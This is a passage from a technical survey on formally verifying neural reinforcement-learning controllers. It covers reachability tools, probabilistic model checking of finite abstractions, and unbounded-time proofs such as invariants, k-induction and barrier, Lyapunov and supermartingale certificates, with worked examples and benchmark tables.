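The table shows the time in seconds to prove each of these eight, along with the 2026 competition results for the same tasks. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete steps and used their own computer, so the times are comparable only within each group of columns. A cross means the tool reached no verdict, and a dash means the organisers list no result.

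| Task | State dimensions | CLIPPER, discrete | CORA, discrete | CROWN-Reach, discrete | CORA, 2026 competition | CROWN-Reach, 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | × | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Cart with rotating arm | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | × | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | × | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | × | × | × | 33.4 | 3,466 |
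| Spacecraft docking | 4 | × | × | × | × | – |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | × | 411.6 | 134.9 |
| Navigation, robust policy | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | × | 2.3 | 22.5 |

CLIPPER is fastest on the first two tasks, but CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation tasks. In those systems the reachable set turns with the vehicle's heading, and CLIPPER returns its sets as boxes, so the wrapping effect makes it split more often.

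CROWN-Reach proved seven of the eight specifications in the competition, but it looks weak in discrete time. It has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its code to include it in their comparison. Their results support a claim about discrete-time verification, but they don't show that CLIPPER would win the competition.

In the CLIPPER experiments, most of the error came from approximating the transitions, even though the tool had their exact equations. The tool never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks, and in the unicycle's policy, only 7 of the 500 neurons could be either active or inactive during the first pass.

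### Where the tools still fail

Long horizons remain hard to verify. The competition's CartPole policy acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, so verification must cover 500 consecutive decisions. CORA proved the specification only after the researchers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of its volume. CROWN-Reach reached no verdict.

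The spacecraft docking task has only four state dimensions and linear equations of motion, yet no tool has solved it in its original form. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this curved specification. CORA's reachable set also grew out of control over the task's 40 seconds, although simulated runs stayed stable. JuliaReach proved the specification only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

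Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces can make a proof succeed where it would otherwise fail, if the set has few uncertain dimensions. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor safe by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. The proof took almost an hour, while CORA needed about half a minute for the same task.

Even when the physics is known, the result of verification can depend on how the model represents time. One benchmark requires a pendulum to swing into a safe range within half a second and stay there. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a policy that updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Immrax, which models the policy as reacting continuously, found a violation. The specification also fails in the discrete version that Akinwande and colleagues used. These results can all be correct because they describe slightly different systems. Engineers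 therefore need to check which model of time matches the real controller before they rely on a proof.

### Training policies that are easier to verify

Changing the policy can also make verification faster. The navigation benchmark includes two policies of the same size for the same task. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. To make the other robust, the researchers trained it on small sets of states instead of single points, so that it would respond similarly to similar states. In the 2026 competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary policy and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. Shen and Chou train for easier verification more directly, by adding a penalty for large reachable sets.

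In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, went further and changed the form of the policy. Their method divides the state space into a grid of boxes. The first layer of the network replaces the exact state with the limits of the box that contains it, and the remaining layers turn those limits into coefficients b, c₁, c₂ and so on. The action is then

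a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …,

where the x's are the exact state. Every state in a box produces the same coefficients, so the policy is exactly linear inside each box. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train it. Afterwards, the verifier reads off one formula per box and never has to approximate the network. If a reachable set crosses the border between boxes, the verifier applies each formula to its own part.

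Tian and colleagues compared these policies with conventional networks that reached the same reward threshold. Their tool verified all 26 test cases. POLAR, which uses Taylor models, verified 20 of the conventional counterparts, and Verisig 2.0 verified 9. The largest difference in verification time was on a task with three state dimensions and a network of four layers with 200 neurons each. The new method took 3.3 seconds, POLAR took 157 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds, or 191 seconds with 20 processor cores.

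On a quadrotor with 12 state dimensions, the new method followed the reachable states for 15 steps in about 18 minutes. The other two tools had completed only two steps when they reached the two-hour limit. Tools for conventional networks have since improved. CORA's 2026 quadrotor proof covers 50 decisions, although for a different policy and specification.

These speedups come from comparing different policies for the same task, so they don't apply to a network that someone has already trained and wants to keep. Some of the tasks were also simple. CartPole needed 16 boxes, but the quadrotor needed only one, so a single linear formula for each control input was enough to reach the required reward. A task that needs a more complicated policy would need more boxes, and in a grid with the same number of divisions along every dimension, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number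 of dimensions.

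## Checking a finite model of the policy and its environment

A reachable set contains every state the system could enter, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) points out that one extremely improbable collision is enough to make the system count as unsafe. Many verifiers instead bound the probability of harm, using a finite model of the continuous system called an abstraction. They divide the state space into finitely many regions, called cells or abstract states, and work out which cells can follow which and with what probability. A model checker, a program that analyses every state of a finite model, then calculates how likely the model is to reach an unsafe cell.

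### From a continuous system to a finite one

The one-number system with a faulty policy is small enough to do by hand. A normal step halves the state, and a faulty step, which has probability 0.1, enlarges it by half. As before, the system starts in [−1, 1] and fails if |s| exceeds 1.2. Only the size of the state matters, so three safe cells are enough:

| Cell | Size of the state | After a normal step (0.9) | After a faulty step (0.1) |
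|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.4 | A | A or B |
| B | above 0.4, up to 0.8 | A | B or C |
| C | above 0.8, up to 1.2 | B | failure |

A faulty step takes the states in A to sizes between 0 and 0.6. This range overlaps both A and B, so the model includes transitions from A to itself and to B. In general, if any real state in one cell can move to another cell, the model must contain that transition. The model is therefore an over-approximation.

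The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each state offers one or more choices and each choice gives a probability distribution over next states. In reinforcement learning, the choices are usually the agent's actions. Here they stand for details that the cells hide, and the model checker assumes the worst one. If Pₖ is the bound on failing within k steps, then

Pₖ(A) = 0.9 · Pₖ₋₁(A) + 0.1 · max(Pₖ₋₁(A), Pₖ₋₁(B))
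Pₖ(B) = 0.9 · Pₖ₋₁(A) + 0.1 · max(Pₖ₋₁(B), Pₖ₋₁(C))
Pₖ(C) = 0.9 · Pₖ₋₁(B) + 0.1

Starting from zero, three rounds give 0.001 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.109 for C, so the failure probability over three steps is at most 0.109.

The true worst case is 0.1. The extra 0.009 comes from a normal step followed by two faults, which multiplies the state by 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125. This sequence causes harm only if the system starts above about 1.07. The system never starts above 1, but the model uses a single value for everything in C. Cutting C at 1 and B at 0.5 removes the error and makes the bound exactly 0.1. This kind of cutting is called refinement.

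### Faulty actions

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, which applies this idea to neural policies whose actions sometimes fail. MOSAIC assumes a deterministic policy, a known deterministic environment and a known probability for each kind of fault, such as an action doing nothing or "sticking" and happening twice.

MOSAIC doesn't use a fixed grid. It creates boxes as it needs them:

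1. Take a box of states and divide it into parts in which the network always chooses the same action. MOSAIC finds these parts by branch and bound.
2. For each part and each possible fault, use interval arithmetic to compute a new box that contains every resulting state. The fault model supplies the probability of moving there.
3. Repeat from the new boxes until the horizon, and stop early at any box that touches a failure state.

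Each part of a box becomes one choice in the MDP. Bacci and Parker prove that the highest failure probability in this MDP is at least as high as the true failure probability of every state in the starting box. If the bound is too high to be useful, MOSAIC splits the starting boxes that cause this and rebuilds the model from the smaller pieces.

MOSAIC was tested on a pendulum (two state dimensions) and on CartPole (four), with each action sticking with probability 0.2. It could verify seven steps on both tasks, which on CartPole normally cover about a seventh of a second. The pendulum model started with about 160,000 abstract states, grew to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took about 50 minutes.

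### Stochastic policies

A stochastic policy can assign a different probability to an action at every point in a box. Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore label each transition with a range of probabilities, which makes the model an interval Markov decision process.

Suppose a car must brake at each of two steps and crashes if it fails to brake at either. In the abstract states it passes through, the policy's probability of not braking lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The model checker takes the worst value at each step, so the chance of braking both times is at least 0.7² = 0.49, and the failure bound is

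1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

The true probability may be much lower. If the policy fails to brake with probability 0.3 at the first step but only 0.1 at the second, the car crashes with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. The bound stays at 0.51 because the model does not connect the value at one step to the value at the next.

With more than two outcomes, the model checker can set every transition's probability to its lower limit, then give the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until that transition reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Repeating this for every abstract state and every step is called robust value iteration.

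The ranges come from the network. A stochastic policy typically computes a score z for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

Bacci and Parker use a MILP solver to find the highest and lowest score for each action in an abstract state. An action's probability is highest when its score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible. If "don't brake" always scores 0 and "brake" scores between 0.85 and 2.2, the probability of not braking lies between 0.1 and 0.3. With more actions, the computed ranges can be wider than the true ones, since the scores may not reach their extremes in the same state.

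If a range is wider than a chosen limit, the tool splits the abstract state. It samples 1,000 points to find a good place to split and runs the slower MILP calculation only if the samples do not already show that the range is too wide. To save time, it can also merge a new abstract state into an earlier one that contains it.

These settings greatly affect the result. The table shows bounds for one adaptive cruise control policy over seven steps. An octagon here is a box with extra diagonal sides.

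| Shape | Widest range allowed | Merging | Abstract states | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagon | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Box | 0.33 | yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Octagon | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Box | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagon | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

Every row describes the same policy, so its true failure probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is high mostly because the model is coarse. On a bouncing-ball task, the tool proved with octagons that failure within 20 steps was impossible, while boxes with merging gave a bound of 0.63. Shapes tailored to the policy's decision boundaries did no better than octagons on cruise control. The seven-step horizon was typically the longest that the tool could check in three hours, and on an inverted pendulum the longest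 was six steps.

Some of the looseness comes from treating the ranges as independent. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) reduces this looseness for systems in which random noise affects each dimension independently, by building that independence into the model. Cells are unnecessary if the environment already has finitely many states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) handles this case for any network architecture, as long as the policy has no memory.

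### Refining the cells that matter

Katz and colleagues studied networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. As in ACAS Xu, the networks approximate a lookup table. Unlike Bacci and Parker, Katz and colleagues included randomness in the environment. In their model, the other aircraft accelerates unpredictably, and the pilot's own aircraft accelerates against the advisory 20% of the time.

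The method starts with one large cell and uses a network verifier to find which advisories are possible in it. If more than one is possible, it splits the cell, down to a minimum size. This produces small cells along the policy's decision boundaries and large cells elsewhere. In a simplified version of the problem, where the other aircraft's initial vertical speed was fixed, the method produced 340,000 cells and an upper bound of 1 on the collision probability, which is true of any policy.

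Most of the error came from the transitions. If a possible outcome overlaps several cells, the method must assign all of its probability to the most dangerous cell. Katz and colleagues therefore also split any cell whose possible successors had very different collision probabilities. With 8.9 million cells, the bound fell to 0.0305. Splitting cells further where the choice of advisory affected the risk lowered the bound to 0.0268, with 12 million cells. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells.

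Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. For encounters that start 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the collision probability is at most 0.0605. The worst case is when both aircraft are descending fast. For level flight, the bounds were close to the collision rates in simulation. The method also revealed an error in how the researchers had generated the policy.

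### Training on the cells

Finding where a network changes its action takes a lot of work, but training the network differently can avoid it. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes before training and gives the network only the limits of the current box. Every state in a box then produces the same action, so the verifier runs the network once per box without analysing its neurons. Tian and colleagues later extended this design with piecewise linear policies, which let the action vary within each box.

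To find the transitions, Trainify computes a box around all possible next states and marks every cell it overlaps as a successor. One of the paper's examples is a car on a hill with position p in [0, 0.2] and velocity v in [0, 0.02]. The action is 0.001, and the next state is

p′ = p + v
v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p).

The new position lies in [0, 0.22] and the new velocity in about [−0.0015, 0.019]. On a regular grid with cells of the original size, this overlaps four cells. (The paper gives the velocity range as [−0.0035, 0.0165], which would leave out some real successors and could make a proof invalid.)

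If the model checker finds a violation, Trainify splits the cells where it occurs and resumes training on the finer grid. It repeats this until every property holds. Halving a cell along all n dimensions would produce 2ⁿ new cells, so Trainify splits only the dimensions that appear in the property. For "the car eventually reaches the hilltop", it splits only position. Trainify doesn't check whether a violation is real, so false alarms also lead to extra splitting and training.

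The hilltop property has no time limit. A finite model makes such properties checkable because any endless run must revisit a state, so the model checker can look for loops that never reach the goal.

Jin and colleagues compared Trainify with conventional training on six control tasks, using 16 combinations of network and property. Trainify produced policies that passed all 16. For the conventional policies, Verisig 2.0 proved eight properties, could not decide two and did not support the other six. Simulation found violations in three of the eight cases that Verisig 2.0 had not proved. Average rewards were similar for both kinds of training.

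Trainify's effect on verification time varied. For a mountain-car network with two layers of 200 neurons, each check took 29 seconds on average, compared with 3,709 seconds for Verisig 2.0 on the conventional network. But CartPole took 3,266 seconds per check with Trainify, and Verisig 2.0 was faster on one small two-dimensional task. Trainify also can't verify policies already trained in the usual way. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to stochastic policies.

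### Grouping states by conditions

Policy predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. An example of a predicate is x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one abstract state, so cells can have shapes other than boxes. Ten predicates produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abstract states, whatever the dimension of the system.

One abstract state can lead to another if the first contains a real state from which the policy's action leads to the second. The verifier uses an SMT solver to check this. Ordinary predicate abstraction allows any available action, so it includes many transitions that the policy would never cause.

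The difficulty is choosing the predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the original 2022 method required predicates supplied by people, full access to the network, and a formal model of the environment. Later versions find the predicates automatically, starting with only "this state is unsafe". They look for a path to failure in the abstract model and, if no real run follows that path, add predicates that rule it out and try again.

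*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to environments with random outcomes. The environment may also be non-deterministic, meaning that several outcomes are possible with unknown probabilities, and the method then assumes the worst case. The policy must be deterministic and the state variables must be whole numbers within fixed limits, but the guarantee covers unlimited time.

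Randomness makes false alarms harder to recognise because a counterexample is now a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the permitted limit. A path may be impossible in the environment, or possible only if the policy chose a different action. Even if every path is real, the total may be wrong. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an abstract starting state has two paths to failure, each with probability 0.3. Their total in the model is 0.6, but if the paths begin in different real states, no single real state has a failure probability above 0.3. The method then adds predicates that separate those starting states.

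The procedure always finishes in principle because there are finitely many real states. Vinzent and colleagues tested it on 32 problems with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The tasks were stacking blocks that may fall, sliding puzzle tiles that may slip, and driving a truck that may drop packages. The method narrowed the worst-case failure probability to a range at most 0.05 wide in 16 of the problems.

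In ten of those 16, the failure probability was at least 0.95, so the method had shown the policy to be very unsafe. The other six had upper limits between 0.19 and 0.41. For example, the method took about two hours to establish that one policy for stacking four blocks had a failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19. In 13 of the 16 unfinished problems, including all four truck problems, the upper limit was still 1.

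General-purpose model checkers did much worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the policies and environments into the input languages of five such tools, and only one tool solved anything. It solved a single problem, taking 180 seconds, while the new method solved the same problem in under 80.

### The cost of more dimensions

A grid with ten cells per dimension has 10⁴ = 10,000 cells for a four-dimensional system such as CartPole, and 10¹², or a trillion, for a quadrotor with twelve dimensions. A computer that processed a million cells per second would need more than 11 days to visit each of the quadrotor's cells once. If the box of possible next states from each cell crosses one cell border in every dimension, it overlaps 2¹² = 4,096 cells, so the model could have around four quadrillion transitions.

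Ten cells per dimension is also coarse. Doubling the resolution multiplies the number of cells by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. Adaptive splitting helps when large cells are enough for most of the state space, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case, and that it would not scale to policies that take images as input. MOSAIC avoids the full grid by building only the abstract states that the system can reach, but their number can multiply with every step.

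More detailed specifications enlarge the model further. To check a rule about the order of events, such as "recharge before entering the tunnel", the model checker must track progress through the rule as well as the system's state. Marzari and colleagues note that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

Storing the transitions for each dimension separately, instead of in one large table, saves memory. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) does this for models built from recorded transitions and reports using up to 23 times less memory than a leading method. Its largest example is a four-dimensional robot model. Other researchers compress the state to a few numbers before they build the finite model. CORA could handle the twelve-dimensional quadrotor because it followed one moving set through the state space without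 dividing up the rest.

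## Proving safety for unlimited time

Most of the proofs described so far stop at a horizon, but a system that runs indefinitely needs an argument that doesn't count steps. Mathematical induction provides one, through a set of states I called an inductive invariant:

- I contains every starting state.
- I contains no unsafe state.
- For every s in I, the next state f(s, π(s)) is also in I.

A run that starts in I can never leave it, so the system is safe forever.

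In the one-number example, [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant. It is the starting set, it contains nothing beyond 1.2, and the closed loop s′ = 0.5s maps it to [−0.5, 0.5], which is inside it. Checking one step therefore proves safety for unlimited time. The bound on the next state doesn't have to be tight, because errors don't accumulate over several steps. A verifier that could only place the next state in [−0.9, 0.9] would still succeed. Plain interval arithmetic fails because its bound, [−1.5, 1.5], extends outside [−1, 1].

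Finding a suitable set is the hard part. The set of all safe states rarely works. In CartPole, a pole tilted by 11 degrees and falling fast is still within the limit but will soon exceed it. The set of starting states may not work either, because the pole can swing slightly beyond its starting range before the policy brings it back.

### Waiting for the reachable sets to stop growing

One way to find an invariant is to compute the set of states reachable at each step until a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones. All later states then lie in that union too, so it is an invariant. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) used this idea in what they describe as the first method for proving neural policies safe for unlimited time.

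The shape of the sets determines whether the calculation ends. In the cruise control task, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. Boxes bound each car's position separately, so they include collisions that can't happen. Octagons also bound the distance between the cars, which removes the false collisions. But the positions keep increasing as the cars drive, so each new octagon contains new states and the calculation doesn't end.

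With template polyhedra, the user chooses which directions to bound. For each direction d, a MILP solver finds the largest value of d · s among the possible next states s, and these values define the sides of the new set. For cruise control, the researchers bounded quantities such as the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds, but not their positions. The sets then stopped growing after 467 steps on average, or about 47 seconds of driving.

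The policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 for the bouncing ball, and the tool had a time limit of five minutes per policy. The bouncing ball figures are from using boxes, which were enough for that task.

| Task | State variables | Policies proved safe | Average steps to an invariant | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
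| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| CartPole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| CartPole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The tool can fail to prove a policy safe because the policy is unsafe, because the over-approximation is too loose, or because time runs out. The third row therefore doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that few policies stay safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. The successful proofs are also limited, since those for cruise control assume that the car in front never brakes, and those for CartPole restrict the pole's angle but not how far the cart travels.

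### Induction over several steps

Some properties hold forever but can't be proved by looking at one step at a time. With k-induction, a property P holds forever if

- P holds in the first k states of every run, and
- whenever P holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

Suppose the one-number policy pushes the wrong way whenever |s| exceeds 1, so that s′ = 1.5s there. The property |s| ≤ 1.2 fails ordinary induction, because 1.1 is a safe state and leads to 1.65. However, no safe state leads to 1.1, because states up to 1 in size shrink to at most 0.5 and larger ones grow to more than 1.5. With k = 2, the verifier only considers pairs of consecutive safe states. The first must have a size of at most 1, so the second is at most 0.5 and the third at most 0.25. This proves the property without having to find the smaller invariant [−1, 1], but the verifier has to analyse k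 copies of the policy together.

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir, Schapira and Katz built k-induction into a tool called whiRL 2.0. For each k, the tool searches for both a violation within k steps and a proof that covers runs of any length. One test case was Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. At each time step, Aurora receives a sending ratio and two measures of delay.

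The tool settled four properties of Aurora with k = 1 or 2. One was false, because Aurora doesn't always reduce its sending rate at the next step when network conditions are poor. The tool then used a binary search to find how high the sending ratio must be before Aurora always reduces the rate. These properties take the network conditions as given and concern only the policy's response, so they are simpler than a claim about where a vehicle will go. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its case studies as well suited to scalable verification.

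The spacecraft docking task was harder. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues started with a policy that had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. In many regions, the verifier found counterexamples for every k the researchers tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft flew steadily away from its target for many steps before turning around. The researchers cut each layer to 20 neurons, changed the reward to favour direct routes and retrained the policy.

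They divided the states into 71 regions and verified that, in every region, the new policy leaves the spacecraft either closer to the target or moving more slowly after k steps, with k between 1 and 12. The spacecraft can't keep slowing down forever, so it must eventually move closer, as long as it stays within the regions that the verifier checked. They did not prove that it then continues all the way to the target.

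### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B that assigns a number to each state. In the version for discrete steps that *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* uses, the conditions are:

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state,
B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
B(s′) ≤ B(s) for every step from s to s′.

B starts at or below zero and never increases, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. B(s) = s² − 1.44 works for the one-number system. It is positive when |s| exceeds 1.2 and at most −0.44 in the starting set, and a step changes it to 0.25s² − 1.44, which is never larger. With the overshooting policy, a step changes it to 2.25s² − 1.44, which is larger unless s = 0, so the third condition fails.

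When time is continuous, a trajectory has to cross the boundary B = 0 to escape, so *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) only needs to show that B is decreasing there. A system with discrete steps can jump over the boundary from further inside, so a verifier has to check the interior as well.

### Proving that the system also reaches its goal

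A spacecraft that never moves may be perfectly safe, but it will never dock. Lyapunov functions prove progress. They work like a measure of energy that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train a neural network V that does both jobs. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy:

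V(s) ≤ β for every starting state,
V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state, and
V(s′) ≤ V(s) − ε whenever V(s) ≤ β and s is not a goal state.

V stays at or below β until the system reaches the goal, which keeps the system out of the unsafe set. If V also has a lower limit, it can't fall forever, so the system must eventually reach the goal. In the one-number system, let the goal be |s| ≤ 0.1. Then V(s) = |s| works with β = 1, α = 1.2 and ε = 0.05. These values guarantee that the system reaches the goal within 18 steps, although it needs at most four.

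In the docking study, the state had four variables, the policy had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and V had two layers of 30. The researchers trained both networks together on sample states and then used an exact network verifier to search for a counterexample. If it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and repeated the process.

The experiments covered five sizes of starting region, with five attempts at each and a limit of 12 hours per attempt. The basic method succeeded once in 25 attempts, on the smallest region. Results improved when V's value was fixed by hand in the goal and unsafe sets, which left the network to learn only the rest. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis.

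To cover more distant starting positions, they trained a chain of five policies, each with its own certificate. Each policy brings the spacecraft into a region where the next policy's certificate applies. The chain covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis, and took a little over nine hours to train and verify. Mandal, Newell and colleagues say the original task starts 150 metres away, so most of that task remains unproven.

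The guarantee of arrival is also weak. The researchers set ε to 10⁻⁷, so V could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0 without breaking any condition. In simulation, policies of similar size usually docked in 50 to 60 steps.

### Certificates for random systems

When outcomes are random, an unlucky step can increase V, so requiring a decrease at every step is too strict. A reach-avoid supermartingale only has to decrease on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define it for a required probability p below 1:

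The function V must satisfy four conditions: V(s) ≥ 0 for every state; V(s) ≤ 1 for every starting state; V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state; and the average of V(s′) is at most V(s) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least p. V behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt and never has favourable odds. The gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever holding £10, because with any higher chance, stopping at £10 would bring their average wealth above £1. For p = 0.9, unsafe states must have a V of at least 10, so the system has at most a 10% chance of reaching one. Because V steadily decreases on average, it can't stay below 10 forever without the system reaching the target.

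A proof of safety alone needs no target, and ε can be zero. Take the faulty one-number policy, which halves the state with probability 0.9 and enlarges it by half with probability 0.1. If V(s) = s⁴, its average after one step is

0.9 · (0.5s)⁴ + 0.1 · (1.5s)⁴ = 0.5625s⁴,

which is never above s⁴. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 in the unsafe set, so the probability of ever failing is at most 1/2.07, or about 0.48. Using s² gives a bound of 0.69. The true worst-case probability is about 0.10, so a valid certificate can still give a poor bound.

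Žikelić and colleagues search for better functions by training V as a neural network, usually together with the policy. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Within three hours per run, they proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision avoidance task.

The verifier checks the average decrease at points on a grid, with a safety margin for the states in between. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly the networks and the transition function can change. Steep functions need a finer grid, which again takes a very large amount of computation in higher dimensions.

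High probabilities of safety are harder to prove because V has to rise further. To prove 99.9% safety, V has to rise from at most 1 in the starting set to at least 1,000 in the unsafe set, while its logarithm only has to rise from at most 0 to at least about 6.9. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds on reach-avoid supermartingales by using the logarithm of V.

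The method was also better at producing verifiable policies than at verifying existing ones. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues gave the policies only a fifth of the usual initial training. The method failed on all three tasks when these policies were held fixed. When it could also adjust the policies, it proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

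### Verifying a simpler program instead

Another approach leaves the network alone and proves the safety of a short program that imitates it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this on a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω. The program has the form a = θ₁η + θ₂ω, where a is the control action. The search makes small random changes to θ₁ and θ₂ and keeps moving towards values that bring the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It arrived at

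a = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

A constraint solver then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate for this program. If the solver fails, the method uses counterexamples to guide a new search. In the example, the solver proved that the pendulum never passes 90 degrees if it starts within 20 degrees of upright. The proof uses polynomial approximations of the pendulum's equations of motion.

A formula with two numbers is much easier to analyse than a network, and it may keep the system safe even when it performs poorly. The paper gives the example of a robot that can stand up with a linear policy but can't learn to walk efficiently with one. However, the proof covers only the program, and the network may act differently. The researchers let the network act only when its action would keep the next state inside the proven invariant, and otherwise use the program's action. In simulations of the pendulum,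 the program's action was never needed.

### Verifying the certificates themselves

Training checks a certificate only at sample points, so a trained certificate proves nothing until a verifier confirms its conditions for every relevant state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls this verification the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions. The conditions cover only one step, but they involve the certificate, the transition function and often the policy together.

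*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extended linear relaxation to bound a certificate's gradient as well, and combined it with branch and bound. The resulting tool verified a certificate with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal timed out. On a smaller certificate that both could handle, the tool took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. The hardest case took 36 minutes and three million regions even though it had only two layers of 64 neurons, so the difficulty depends on more than the size of the network.

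These results concern control barrier functions, which show that a safe action exists in every state of the invariant, but not that a particular policy chooses it.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues build verification into training. They pass whole sets of states through the certificate network and calculate the training loss from the resulting bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with up to nine dimensions. On an eight-dimensional system, it took one second on average. FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates between training and verification, took 48 seconds on the same system and succeeded in 80% of runs.

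Run time depended less on a system's dimension than on the form of its equations. The nine-dimensional system took 1.1 seconds, while a two-dimensional system with exponential terms took 19 seconds. FOSSIL solved the same two-dimensional system in 0.1 seconds. The certificates in the study's architecture comparison had at most ten neurons per layer, and none of the benchmarks included a neural policy. The results therefore show progress on certificates but not yet on large policies.

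Other recent work makes the check simpler or more exact. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a certificate to be valid, so a violation shows that the certificate is invalid rather than that the bounds were loose. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) restricts the search to functions that never decrease as any state variable increases. Within a box, such a function is largest at the upper corner, so the method can check a finite number of points instead of the continuous set. The restriction excludes some valid certificates, and when the method also designs the policy, that policy must be monotone.

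All of these methods require some knowledge of the transitions. In the one-number system, the closed loop maps the safe interval [−1.2, 1.2] into [−0.6, 0.6]. The safe interval therefore remains invariant even if an unmodelled disturbance moves the state by up to 0.6 at every step. A proof over unlimited time can rely on this margin only if the disturbance is known never to exceed 0.6.

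## Assumptions that limit earlier methods, and the two that RAVE relaxes

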